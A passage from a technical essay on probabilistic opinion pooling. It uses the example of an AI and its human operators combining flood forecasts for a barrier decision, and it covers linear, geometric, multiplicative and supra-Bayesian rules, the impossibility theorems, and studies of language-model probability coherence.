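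A report of 0.50 has no effect under upco, because its odds are 1. This is a mistake for a river with a prior of 0.10, because a source that reports 0.50 has seen evidence that multiplied the odds by nine. Easwaran and colleagues allow for neutral points other than 0.50. With a neutral point of 0.10, the operators' 0.60 multiplies the AI's odds by 13.5, which again gives combined odds of 256.5.

A report of 0.50 can also reflect a great deal of knowledge. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair has better grounds for giving heads 0.50 than a stranger has for giving it 0.35, but upco would return the stranger's 0.35. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that upco is specially suited to opinions about chances. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The experienced tosser gives these three hypotheses probabilities of 0.01, 0.98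 and 0.01, and the stranger gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Multiplying and rescaling gives the fair coin a probability of 0.977, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.495. The evidence from the thousand tosses therefore affects the result when the sources report on the chance instead of the next toss.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) defend upco by arguing that the order in which someone learns other people's probabilities should not matter. Suppose a reader gives Candidate X a 40% chance of winning, then reads a columnist who gives 80%. A second columnist writes about a candidate for a different seat. After each column, the reader pools their own probability with the columnist's and adjusts their other opinions by Jeffrey conditionalization, which leaves unchanged their probabilities conditional on the candidate winning and on the candidate losing. The reader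 ends up with the same information whichever column they read first, so they should end up with the same probabilities.

In their example, the reader gives 0.3 to both candidates winning, 0.1 to only X winning, 0.2 to only the other winning and 0.4 to neither. The second columnist gives the other candidate 60%. Under upco, the reader multiplies the probabilities of the two cases in which X wins by 8, and those of the two in which X loses by 2, after reading the first column. The reader multiplies by 6 or 4 in the same way after reading the second. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the reader finishes with 18/29, or 0.62, for both candidates winning. Averaging probabilities instead would have given 0.456 in one order and 0.479 in the other.

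Pettigrew and Weisberg also prove that upco is the only rule that always passes this test among rules that meet four conditions:

- If one source is at 0.50, raising the other source's probability raises the result.
- Two reports of 0.50 give 0.50.
- Small changes in a report don't produce sudden jumps.
- Swapping the two reports makes no difference.

The last condition is the hardest to accept when the sources are an AI and its operators. If the AI has the better record, a night on which it says 0.95 and they say 0.60 is not equivalent to a night on which the numbers are reversed. Pettigrew and Weisberg limit their claim to equally competent and well-informed sources, though they think the result suggests a weighted form of upco for other cases. They also accept that order sometimes should matter, as when a pundit takes offence at being interviewed second and gives wild answers. Order should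 also matter when operators see the AI's number before they form their own.

### Same evidence or different evidence?

The choice between the geometric and multiplicative pools depends mainly on whether the AI and its operators have the same or different evidence. The table compares the two rules using the earlier gauge reading, which was four times as likely without a flood as with one. It covers the case where both the AI and the operators see the reading and the case where only the operators do. The multiplicative pool uses the prior of 0.10.

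| Rule | Who sees the reading | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | AI and operators | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| Geometric | Operators only | 0.727 | 0.572 |
| Multiplicative | AI and operators | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| Multiplicative | Operators only | 0.985 | 0.985 |

When only the operators see the reading, the geometric pool divides the pooled odds by two instead of four, because the operators have half the weight. When both parties see it, the multiplicative pool divides the odds by sixteen, because it counts the same reading twice.

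External Bayesianity is therefore a reasonable requirement when the sources have the same evidence. Dietrich and List explain why it is no longer compelling when they don't. Suppose the AI reads one gauge and the operators read another, and each reading is four times as likely without a flood as with one. Both sources update just as they would if they had shared a single reading, so external Bayesianity would require the pooled odds of a flood to fall by a factor of four. But there are two readings, so the odds should fall by a factor of sixteen.

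Whether a rule should preserve unanimity depends on the same distinction, as in Dietrich's 70% puzzle. So the appropriate rule can change if the parties share everything they know before pooling, even if nobody's probability changes.

On many nights, whether the barrier closes depends on whether the AI and the operators have separate evidence. Suppose the AI's probability is 0.70, the operators' is 0.60, and the prior is 0.10. The geometric pool gives 0.65, so the barrier stays open. The multiplicative pool gives 0.97, so it closes. An owner who doesn't know whether the evidence is separate can weight the two results by how likely each case is. The barrier should then close if the probability that the evidence is separate is above about 0.47.

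Usually the AI and its operators share some evidence, such as the public weather forecast, and each also knows something the other doesn't. If the shared evidence can be identified, it belongs in the prior. In the third row of numbers above, the multiplicative pool counted the reading twice only because the prior did not include it. Including it lowers the prior odds from 1/9 to 1/36 and brings the result back to 0.985. Dietrich and List warn that with three or more sources, some evidence may be common to only a few of them, which calls for a more complicated rule. Private evidence may also be correlated, in which case multiplying overstates its combined strength.

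Some rules fall between these two. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) combines likelihoods by raising each to a power. Powers that sum to one implicitly treat the sources as completely redundant, which tends to give cautious probabilities. Setting every power to one treats the sources as independent, which may give overconfident probabilities. For the barrier, the AI's evidence multiplied the odds by 171 and the operators' by 13.5. Powers of 0.5 give the geometric pool's 0.842, powers of 1 give the multiplicative pool's 0.996, and powers of 0.75 give 0.974. Koliander and colleagues define a pool of this form, called generalized multiplicative pooling, in which the powers can be any real numbers.

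Roche recommends learning the powers from past cases when there are enough cases to do so. In a data set on breast cancer diagnosis, the powers he learned for different measurements had no clear relation to how well each measurement separated the diagnoses on its own, because he fitted the powers jointly and they therefore also depended on how much the measurements overlapped.

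## Preserving independence, and the impossibility theorems

So far the AI and its operators have disagreed only about whether a flood is coming. Most flood defences depend on several uncertain factors, so the pooled distribution also has to cover how those factors are related. Suppose the land behind the barrier has two drainage pumps. The operators give each pump a 0.9 probability of failing tonight, while the AI gives each 0.1. The AI and the operators both treat the failures as independent, so they each multiply their two probabilities to get the probability that both pumps fail.

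| | Operators | AI | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Only the first fails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Only the second fails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither fails | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, both pools give each pump a 0.5 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the probability of a double failure would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The geometric pool gives 0.25, but the linear pool gives 0.41. Suppose a double failure costs 10, and hiring a mobile pump for 3 would prevent the loss. Hiring one is then worthwhile under the linear pool but not under the geometric pool.

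The geometric pool keeps the independence but changes a probability on which the sources agree. Both give "only the first fails" a probability of 0.09, and the pool raises it to 0.25. Any rule that gives each pump a 0.5 probability of failing cannot preserve both the agreed independence and the agreed 0.09.

The linear pool's 0.41 makes sense as uncertainty about which source to believe. If the first pump fails, the pooled probability that the second fails rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Both sources treat the two failures as independent, but the first failure is evidence about which source to believe. The operators gave it probability 0.9 and the AI gave it 0.1, so by Raiffa's formula the operators' weight rises to 0.9 and the AI's falls to 0.1. The probability that the second pump fails is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

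In general, suppose one source has weight w and gives two independent events probabilities a₁ and b₁, while the other gives them a₂ and b₂. The linear pool's probability for both events then differs from the product of its separate probabilities by

w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

For the pumps this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, the gap between 0.41 and 0.25. The gap disappears only if one source has all the weight or the sources agree about at least one of the events. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) traces the problem to the statistician Udny Yule in 1903.

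### What the geometric pool keeps

The geometric pool keeps any number of pumps independent, because each source's probability for a combination is a product with one factor for each pump, and raising such products to powers and multiplying them gives another product of the same form. Koliander and colleagues call this property factorization preservation and introduce it as a weaker alternative to independence preservation. They also list it for the multiplicative pool, though the correction for the prior must then be a product too.

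Independence preservation applies to any two events that every source treats as independent, however complicated the events are. Two events are independent when P(both) × P(neither) equals P(only the first) × P(only the second). With just four cells, all with positive probability, each of these terms is the probability of a single cell. The geometric pool multiplies the sources' probabilities cell by cell, so the equation still holds. With five cells, one of the terms must be the sum of two cells' probabilities, and the geometric pool doesn't preserve sums.

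Pennock and Wellman show that this causes trouble in practice when two independent events both influence a third. Suppose the AI and the operators each assign probability 0.5 to a storm surge and 0.5 to heavy rain upstream, and treat the two as independent, so they agree on 0.25 for both together. They also agree on the chance of a flood in every case except when surge and rain occur together, where the AI gives a flood 0.9 and the operators give it 0.1. Applied to the eight combinations of surge, rain and flood, the geometric pool gives surge and rain together a probability of 0.17. It gives each of them 0.44 separately, so they would need a joint probability of about 0.20 to remain independent.

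The disagreement about floods causes this. When surge and rain coincide, the geometric average of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.3 for both "flood" and "no flood". Before rescaling, these sum to 0.6, compared with 1 in the other cases. The geometric pool therefore makes a surge with rain less likely merely because the sources disagree about what would follow. The linear pool keeps the agreed probability of 0.25.

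Pennock and Wellman prove that the geometric pool keeps a narrower class of independences, in which one event is independent of some others given the outcomes of all the rest. For example, if a model contains only a storm and the surge and rain it can cause, the pool keeps surge and rain independent given the storm. The flood example falls outside this class. If a flood came without a surge, rain is more likely to have caused it, so surge and rain are not independent given the flood.

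### The dictatorship theorems

The modern argument began when the philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed that groups average their probabilities, using weights based on the members' ratings of one another. Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 that averaging can make two events dependent even when every member considers them independent. He considered this a serious defect because he thought that theory usually settles which events are independent before anyone assigns numbers.

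Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied with a theorem. It applies to rules that accept every combination of distributions over three or more cells and that meet these conditions:

- The pooled probability of each cell depends only on the sources' probabilities for that cell.
- If every source gives a cell zero, the pool does too.
- If every source treats two events as independent, the pool does too.

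The only rules that meet all three conditions are dictatorships, which always return the same source's distribution. Such a rule would always ignore either the AI or its operators.

The proof starts from the result that the first two conditions lead to a weighted average. Take any source with a positive weight w, and suppose it gives four cells probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, while every other source gives them 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. The chosen source then gives the events "first or second cell" and "second or third cell" probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the others give them 2/3 and 1/3. Every source gives the overlap, the second cell, a probability of 2/9, which equals 1/3 × 2/3, so every source treats the events as independent. The weighted average gives the events probabilities of (2 − w)/3 and (1 + w)/3, with the same overlap of 2/9, so preserving independence requires (2 − w)(1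 + w) = 2. The only solutions are w = 0 and w = 1. Since w is positive, it must be 1, and the other sources have zero weight.

With only three cells, two events can be independent only if one of them is certain or impossible, so the proof needs probabilities of zero. The theorem still holds, but it concerns independences that hardly anyone would want to preserve.

Lehrer and Wagner's theorem does not cover the geometric pool, which breaks the first condition because rescaling makes each cell's probability depend on the others. In 1987 Genest and Wagner proved a theorem that does cover it. As Pennock and Wellman state the result, it requires only that the pooled probability of a cell be proportional to some function of the sources' probabilities for that cell. The linear pool, the geometric pool and most other proposed rules meet this weaker condition. If there are at least five cells, no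 such rule preserves every independence unless it is a dictatorship.

Genest showed in 1984 that two conditions that each look reasonable, and don't involve independence, together allow only dictatorship, where the rule copies one source. Marginalisation requires an event's pooled probability to be the same whether the sources pool over a fine or a coarse division of the possibilities. External Bayesianity requires the result to be the same whether updating on shared evidence happens before or after pooling. Pennock and Wellman's statement of the theorem also requires the rule to preserve unanimity.

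The linear pool shows why the two conditions conflict. With three or more cells, any rule that satisfies marginalisation and preserves unanimity is a weighted average, and an average with fixed weights is externally Bayesian only if one source has all the weight. Koliander and colleagues prove a version for probability densities, in which eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together imply dictatorship, without assuming unanimity preservation.

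Economists and philosophers already knew of similar results for other kinds of opinion, including Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem for rankings and versions for yes/no judgements. *Consensus in Motion* explains that a weighted average of probabilities can combine opinions on logically connected questions without a dictator, so probabilities at first seem to avoid the problem. Further requirements can still lead to dictatorship. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers rules that rank acts instead of returning probabilities. It finds that if there are at least four possibilities, a rule that meets its regularity conditions must follow one expert if it is to give the same ranking whether opinions are combined before or after updating. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) finds that a form of protection against dishonest reports also leads to dictatorship when combined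 with eventwise independence.

None of this affects a system that pools probabilities for a single yes/no question. If the only cells are "flood" and "no flood", the geometric pool meets both of Genest's conditions, and there are no two uncertain events whose independence it could destroy. The theorems matter to the barrier's owner only when the software distinguishes shallow floods from deep ones or tracks the pumps.

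### Rules and conditions

The table applies when there are at least five cells, every probability is positive, and the linear and geometric pools give weight to more than one source. Most entries follow a larger comparison by Koliander and colleagues.

| Condition | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Copy one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
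| Marginalisation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keeps an agreed product structure | No | Yes | If the prior has it too | Yes |
| Keeps every agreed independence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treats the sources alike | With equal weights | With equal weights | Yes | No |

Copying one source meets ten of the twelve conditions listed by Koliander and colleagues, more than any other rule. They conclude that a rule can satisfy many axioms without being useful. Counting conditions is therefore a poor way to choose a rule, and the owner has to decide which conditions matter for the system at hand.

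### Which independences deserve protection

Lehrer and Wagner give up the third of their conditions. Their example is a group of people who assign winning probabilities to racehorses. If the four cells in their proof are horses, everyone's probabilities make "the first or second horse wins" independent of "the second or third horse wins". This independence is an accident of the numbers, and nobody would mind if the pooled probabilities lost it.

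The reply is convincing for racehorses but less so for pumps, where people often assume independence before they choose any numbers. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that independence matters in situations such as repeated trials, and that averaging can produce puzzling results there.

Pennock and Wellman show that no rule can preserve unanimity, meet the proportionality condition and avoid dictatorship, even if it has to preserve only the independences between events that somebody has named, such as "surge" and "rain", and not the accidental ones. If the unanimity requirement is dropped too, a rule that ignores everyone's probabilities and gives all cells the same probability qualifies, but it is useless.

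A more promising approach is to choose the independences in advance and build the rule around them. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner 2011) reports a natural method that works for any fixed, finite list of partitions. In a causal model, the owner could pool the probabilities of a surge, of rain, and of a flood given each combination of the two. Surge and rain stay independent because the software multiplies their pooled probabilities. In the earlier example they would keep their agreed 0.25, and the probability of a flood given both would be 0.5.

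But the order of the steps can change the result. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one source gives event A a probability of 0.2, and event B a probability of 0.4 if A happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other source's probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging the probabilities of A first, and then those of B given A, makes the probability of both events 0.30. Averaging the probabilities of B first, and then those of A given B, makes it 0.33. Pennock and Wellman prove that the result depends on the order for every step-by-step rule that preserves unanimity and isn't a dictatorship.

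This seems tolerable for the pumps and the barrier, because surges cause floods and not the reverse, so an engineer has a good reason to begin with the surge. The method is harder to defend for two medical symptoms or two share prices, where neither comes first. It also requires the AI and its operators to agree on the causal diagram. If the AI's model links surge and rain and the operators' model doesn't, they have no agreed independence to preserve.

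### One distribution to act on

Another reply to the theorems is that a pool summarises several people's beliefs, so it doesn't have to behave like one person's beliefs. This is a fair defence of a panel that publishes its average and then disbands, because the experts keep their own opinions and no one has to revise the average when new evidence arrives.

An AI that acts on the pooled probabilities can't rely on this defence so easily, because its decisions have to be consistent. Suppose one part of the software averages the sources' probabilities that each pump will fail and multiplies the results, which gives 0.25 for a double failure, while another part averages their probabilities for the double failure and gets 0.41. One part would hire the mobile pump and the other would cancel it. The AI needs to calculate every probability it uses from a single distribution.

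The impossibility theorems don't rule out coherent pooling. The linear pool's probabilities for the pumps all come from one distribution, and so do the geometric pool's. Coherence requires the probabilities to add up, but it doesn't require them to preserve an independence that the sources accepted. If the AI pools once, over the most detailed division of the possibilities it will need, and then updates by Bayes' rule, it behaves like a single agent whichever pooling rule it used.

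An AI that collects new reports every hour can end up reversing its own plans if it uses a linear pool with fixed weights. At six o'clock it could plan to leave the barrier open if the gauge gives a certain reading, then close it at seven when that reading arrives and both sources update, even though it has learned nothing else. External Bayesianity prevents such reversals when both sources see the evidence, so it matters much more to this AI than to the panel.

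Losing independence also makes computation harder. Twenty yes/no events have over a million combinations, and models of that size are manageable only because most events don't influence each other directly. Pennock and Wellman point out that a single network representing the linear pool would generally need a link between every pair of events. The software can avoid building that network by keeping the two sources' models separate and averaging the probabilities they produce. For a conditional probability, it has to average the joint probabilities and the probabilities of the condition separately, then divide the first average by the second, as in 0.41/0.5 for the pumps.

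Whether the AI should keep an agreed independence depends on why the sources disagree. The operators may distrust the pumps because they think the pumps' shared fuel is contaminated. If so, whoever is right about one pump is right about the other, and with equal trust in the two sources the probability of a double failure is 0.41. Multiplying the pooled probabilities would understate the danger, and by a larger factor with more pumps. With ten pumps on the same fuel, the probability that all fail is 0.17, while multiplying gives 0.001. But if the operators have a separate reason for distrusting each pump, a source could easily be right about one and wrong about the other. If being right about one doesn't make a source any more or less likely to be right about the other, multiplying gives the correct probability of a double failure, 0.25. An owner who finds the two explanations equally likely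 should put the probability at 0.33 and hire the mobile pump.

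## When the sources divide events differently

How finely the sources divide the possibilities can change the decision under the geometric pool, although it barely affected the pool in the earlier example with three cells. On the question "flood or no flood", the geometric pool of the AI's 0.95 and the operators' 0.60 is 0.842, so the barrier closes. Now suppose the software treats minor and major floods as separate outcomes, while the AI and the operators each keep the same total probability of a flood.

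| | Minor flood | Major flood | No flood | Any flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Operators | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.264 | 0.236 | 0.764 |

The geometric pool is now below the 0.8 threshold, and the barrier stays open.

Splitting "flood" into minor and major floods changes the result because the geometric pool multiplies the sources' probabilities before it adds up the cells. With a single flood cell, "flood" contributes √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.755 before rescaling. With separate cells for minor and major floods, it contributes √(0.90 × 0.10) + √(0.05 × 0.50) = 0.458. "No flood" contributes 0.141 either way, so the split multiplies the odds of a flood by 0.607. The AI expects a minor flood and the operators mostly expect a major one, so neither cell gets a high probability from both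 sources.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, splitting an event never raises its contribution, and leaves it unchanged only if both sources divide the event in the same proportions. So splitting "flood" can lower the pooled probability of a flood, and splitting "no flood" can raise it. Suppose both sources describe the depth of any flood with bell curves of equal spread. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, splitting "flood" by depth multiplies its contribution by 0.607 again. At four standard deviations the factor is 0.135, and the pooled probability of a flood is 0.42, lower than either source's.

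The linear pool avoids this because averaging the sources' probabilities for each of two events and then adding the results gives the same answer as adding first and then averaging. This property is called marginalisation, and by Genest's theorem, it conflicts with external Bayesianity.

A pool with a single "flood" cell can't be properly updated when a later gauge reading favours a major flood over a minor one. This is a reason to use finer cells even if the losses depend only on whether a flood comes, which makes two cells seem natural. Finer cells also let the multiplicative pool reflect conflicting evidence about the flood's size. If the AI's evidence points to a minor flood and the operators' separate evidence points to a major one, each counts against the flood the other party expects, and the plain product falls from 0.966 to 0.852. The owner should fix the partition before the reports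 come in, because anyone who picks it afterwards can influence the answer.

### No common partition

Suppose the AI reports on depth, as above, while the operators report on cause, giving 0.57 to a flood from a sea surge, 0.03 to a flood from the river and 0.40 to no flood. The coarsest partition that can express both reports has five cells, one for "no flood" and one for each of the four combinations of depth and cause. Neither party has given a probability for any of the four combinations, so someone has to supply them.

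The software could split each reported probability evenly, so that the AI's 0.90 for a minor flood becomes 0.45 from a surge and 0.45 from the river. The geometric pool then gives a flood a probability of 0.794, and the barrier stays open. The software could instead split each probability using the other party's proportions. Both sources then break floods down in the same way, the pooled probability of a flood returns to 0.842, and the barrier closes. The decision therefore depends on how the software fills in details that neither party reported. The linear pool gives a flood a probability of 0.775 in both cases, but its probability of a major flood from a surge is 0.155 with even splits and 0.039 with the other party's proportions.

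Asking the sources for their missing probabilities is better than guessing them. If the sources have no opinion, the owner can go back to the two cells that both have given probabilities for, at least when the decision depends only on those cells.

Sometimes one source has never considered an event. Suppose 0.08 of the operators' 0.60 is for a lock gate failing and flooding the town, and the AI's model doesn't include the lock gate. If the software records the missing number as zero, the geometric pool gives the event zero probability, however likely the operators think it is. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, call the linear pool more conservative for this reason.

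But giving no probability for an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. The owner could read the AI's 0.95 as the probability of a flood if the gate holds. The operators' corresponding probability is 0.52/0.92 = 0.565, and the geometric pool of the two is 0.83. Adding back the operators' 0.08 for a gate failure gives 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.83 = 0.85. This reading would be wrong for an AI trained on the record of all past floods, whatever their cause, because its 0.95 would already allow for gate failures.

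### Pooling the basic events first

The owner could also pool probabilities for a few chosen events and derive the rest. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) calls the chosen events premises. In its example, a group pools its members' probabilities for "rain" and for "heat". The group then calculates the probability of "rain and heat" from those two numbers and an estimate of how the events are correlated, which it can also pool. Eventwise independence applies only to the premises, so the pooled probability of "rain and heat" may depend on the sources' probabilities for "rain".

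Which rules the owner can use depends on how the premises are logically connected. Suppose the rule must also give probability 1 to anything that every source considers certain. If three premises are logically independent, the owner must then use the linear pool, with the same weights for each premise, but the owner can use other rules if the premises form a chain in which each implies the next.

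That freedom is useful for the barrier, because "major flood" implies "flood". With both as premises, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.842 for a flood and 0.187 for a major flood, which leaves about 0.66 for a minor one. The pooled probability of reaching a water level never increases with the level, because each source's probability falls as the level rises and averaging the log-odds preserves that order. Asking about more depths can't change the pooled probability of a flood. But the rule is no longer externally Bayesian when the shared evidence concerns depth.

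No formal test determines which events are basic. Dietrich and List suggest using sentences that aren't built from simpler ones, which rules out "it will rain or it will snow". They accept that which sentences qualify depends on the choice of language. An AI that models air pressure and tides has different basic events from operators who think about streets and cellars.

Pooling premises can also change the probability of a conclusion on which both parties already agree. Suppose both give a flood 0.60, the AI entirely because of a surge and the operators entirely because of rain, and either would cause a flood. A linear pool with equal weights gives each cause 0.30. If the owner treats the causes as independent, the probability of a flood falls to 0.51. The lower figure is defensible if the agreement was a coincidence, since each party thinks the other's reason is mistaken.

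### Joining models that share a variable

Markov melding joins whole models that have only some variables in common. In *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2018) used it to combine a model of weekly data on suspected flu cases in intensive care with a model of the severity of the 2009 influenza strain. The two models shared a quantity related to the number of intensive-care admissions.

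For the barrier, suppose the AI's model connects satellite data to floods. The operators' model connects a lock-keeper's calls to floods, and floods to the drainage pumps. The only shared variable, F, is whether a flood comes. Melding pools the two prior distributions for F and keeps everything else that each model says given F:

P(F, satellite, call, pumps) = P_pool(F) × P_AI(satellite | F) × P_ops(call, pumps | F).

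The owner then updates on tonight's satellite data and call. In the earlier case, the priors were 0.10 and 0.20, and the two pieces of evidence multiplied the odds by 171 and 6. With a geometric pool of the priors, melding gives a flood a probability of 0.994, the same as the multiplicative pool with a group prior. The AI's flood probability also affects the combined probability that the pumps will be overwhelmed, even though the AI has no probability for the pumps. If the operators' model gives the pumps a 0.5 chance of being overwhelmed in a flood and 0.1 otherwise, regardless of the call, the combined probability is 0.50.

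The formula assumes that, once we know whether a flood comes, the remaining variables in one model are independent of those in the other. This assumption fails if wind that shows up in the satellite data could also cut power to the pumps. Goudie and colleagues also warn that melding can mislead when the models, priors or data strongly conflict, and recommend resolving the conflict first.

### Questions that only look alike

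Two reports can use the same label for different events. Suppose the AI's 0.95 is for water above 3.0 metres at the gauge, while the operators' 0.60 is for water above the quay wall, at 3.2 metres. Both numbers follow from the same distribution if water that passes 3.0 metres has a 63% chance of also passing 3.2. If only water over the quay does damage, the right probability is 0.60 and the barrier should stay open, but using the geometric pool would lead to closing it.

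No choice of weights fixes this. The owner has to write down what counts as a flood, where, and by what time, and then ask both parties about that event. If only the old answers are available, someone has to estimate the figure that connects them, such as the 63%.

Forecasting researchers face the same problem when they write logically related questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) gave every question a title, detailed resolution criteria and a date. A language model then checked each set of related questions and rejected it if, for example, one question's criteria did not truly negate the other's. A similar check before pooling would take little effort, though a language model could miss a mismatch that an engineer would notice.

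### How consistent are language models?

Asking an AI more questions can fill in a partition only if its answers are consistent with each other. They should be consistent even across separate conversations. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that separate prompts produce separate estimates, but the events still belong to one probability space.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. When they asked about one label at a time, Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, this difference was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities, and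 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no".

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely next-day stock returns were to fall within given ranges. They measured the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Changing each probability by at most this amount is enough to make the whole set coherent, and no smaller limit would be. The models' averages ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

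Most of their further tests used GPT-OSS-120B. It became less coherent when they added questions about two stocks or two days jointly, so it may also be less coherent when asked about combinations of depth and cause. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. Adding an irrelevant note from the user, such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", increased the incoherence. The barrier's software should therefore probably ask for every cell in one prompt and leave out the operators' number, though this evidence comes from one model and one kind of question.

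The best recent models do well on a harder test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event directly, and also for the numbers needed to calculate it case by case. The cases might be that a news source is careful or that it is careless, which the model has to judge from the source's record. The direct and calculated probabilities differed by an average of 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. The average for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 0.37, rising to 0.80 on claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words. An error of 0.80 in the AI's log-odds could matter for the barrier, because at half weight it moves the geometric pool by 0.40, enough to lower 0.842 to 0.78.

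Potash also separated inconsistency that varied with the wording from inconsistency that persisted across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's came mostly from wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much more of Gemini's gap persisted, and averaging would not remove that part.

More coherent forecasters are often more accurate, although a forecaster who is certain of something absurd can still be perfectly coherent. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. In Potash's tests, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors for every model. An owner could therefore treat a large gap as a warning that tonight's flood probability may be inaccurate, before knowing whether a flood will come.

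### Correcting reports that don't add up

Suppose the AI gives "flood" 0.95 and, when asked separately, gives "no flood" 0.10. A standard repair is to replace these with the nearest coherent probabilities, which must sum to 1, and the result depends on the measure of distance. Minimizing squared distance subtracts the same amount from each number, giving 0.925 and 0.075. Minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence scales both by the same factor, giving 0.905 and 0.095.

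Pettigrew asks whether to make this correction before or after pooling. The order makes no difference with the linear pool and squared distance, which give a flood 0.7625 either way, or with the geometric pool and proportional scaling, which give 0.791. The order can matter when the pairs are mixed. If the owner corrects the AI's numbers by squared distance and then pools geometrically, the result is 0.811 and the barrier closes. If the owner pools first, the geometric pool's own rescaling gives 0.791, nothing remains to correct, and the barrier stays open. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distance measures, squared distance is the only one for which the order never matters with the linear pool. For the geometric pool, the only such measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, provided one measures from the coherent probabilities to the reported ones.

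Predd and colleagues (2009) proved a theorem that gives a reason to make the correction: moving to the nearest coherent probabilities improves the total score whatever happens, if the distance measure matches the score. In the example, the correction lowers the total squared error on the two questions from 0.0125 to 0.0113 if a flood comes, and from 1.7125 to 1.7113 if it doesn't. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total. If a flood comes, the squared error on "flood" rises from 0.0025 to 0.0056.

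In practice the gains may be hard to find. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, found where GPT-4o mini's answers conflicted, and adjusted those answers. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Potash's results suggest this is partly because the better of two conflicting answers varies by model. When Gemini's direct answer and case-by-case calculation differed widely, the calculation was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

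Correction and pooling can also happen in one step. Osherson and Vardi (2006) proposed choosing the coherent probabilities with the smallest average squared distance from all the sources' reports. This still works if some sources skip some questions, because the average can leave out missing answers. But the way each source divides events then affects the result, even with squared distance. Suppose the AI answers only "flood", with 0.95, and the operators answer only "minor flood" and "major flood", with 0.10 and 0.50. The closest coherent probabilities are 0.217 for a minor flood and 0.617 for a major one, which makes a flood 0.833 instead of the linear pool's 0.775. The gap of 0.35 between the AI's probability and the operators' total is spread equally over three answers. Two of those are the operators', so their total changes twice as much as the AI's probability. If they had divided floods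 into four kinds with the same total, the result would be 0.88. With the original two kinds, counting each of the operators' answers twice gives 0.775 again.

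## Treating the reports as evidence: supra-Bayesian pooling

Bayes' rule can combine both reports at once, as well as letting one party learn from the other. Supra-Bayesian pooling treats the AI's 0.95 and the operators' 0.60 as data, in three steps:

1. Choose a prior for the event, such as the river's long-run flood frequency of 0.10.
2. Build a model that gives the probability of each possible pair of reports if a flood is coming, and if it isn't.
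3. When the reports arrive, update the prior by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the AI gives a probability of about 0.95 and the operators give about 0.60, and that this pair of reports occurs on 6% of flood nights and 0.1% of other nights. The pair is 60 times as likely on a flood night, so it raises the odds of a flood from 1/9 to 60/9, a probability of 0.87. The combined probability can also fall outside the range of the two reports. If the pair occurred on only 0.5% of flood nights, and still on 0.1% of other nights, the result would be 0.36, lower than both.

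Dietrich credits the approach to Morris in 1974. Lindley and French developed it in the 1980s, as did Genest and Schervish. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (1985), Genest and Schervish asked how much a decision maker can infer from the reports without a full model of them.

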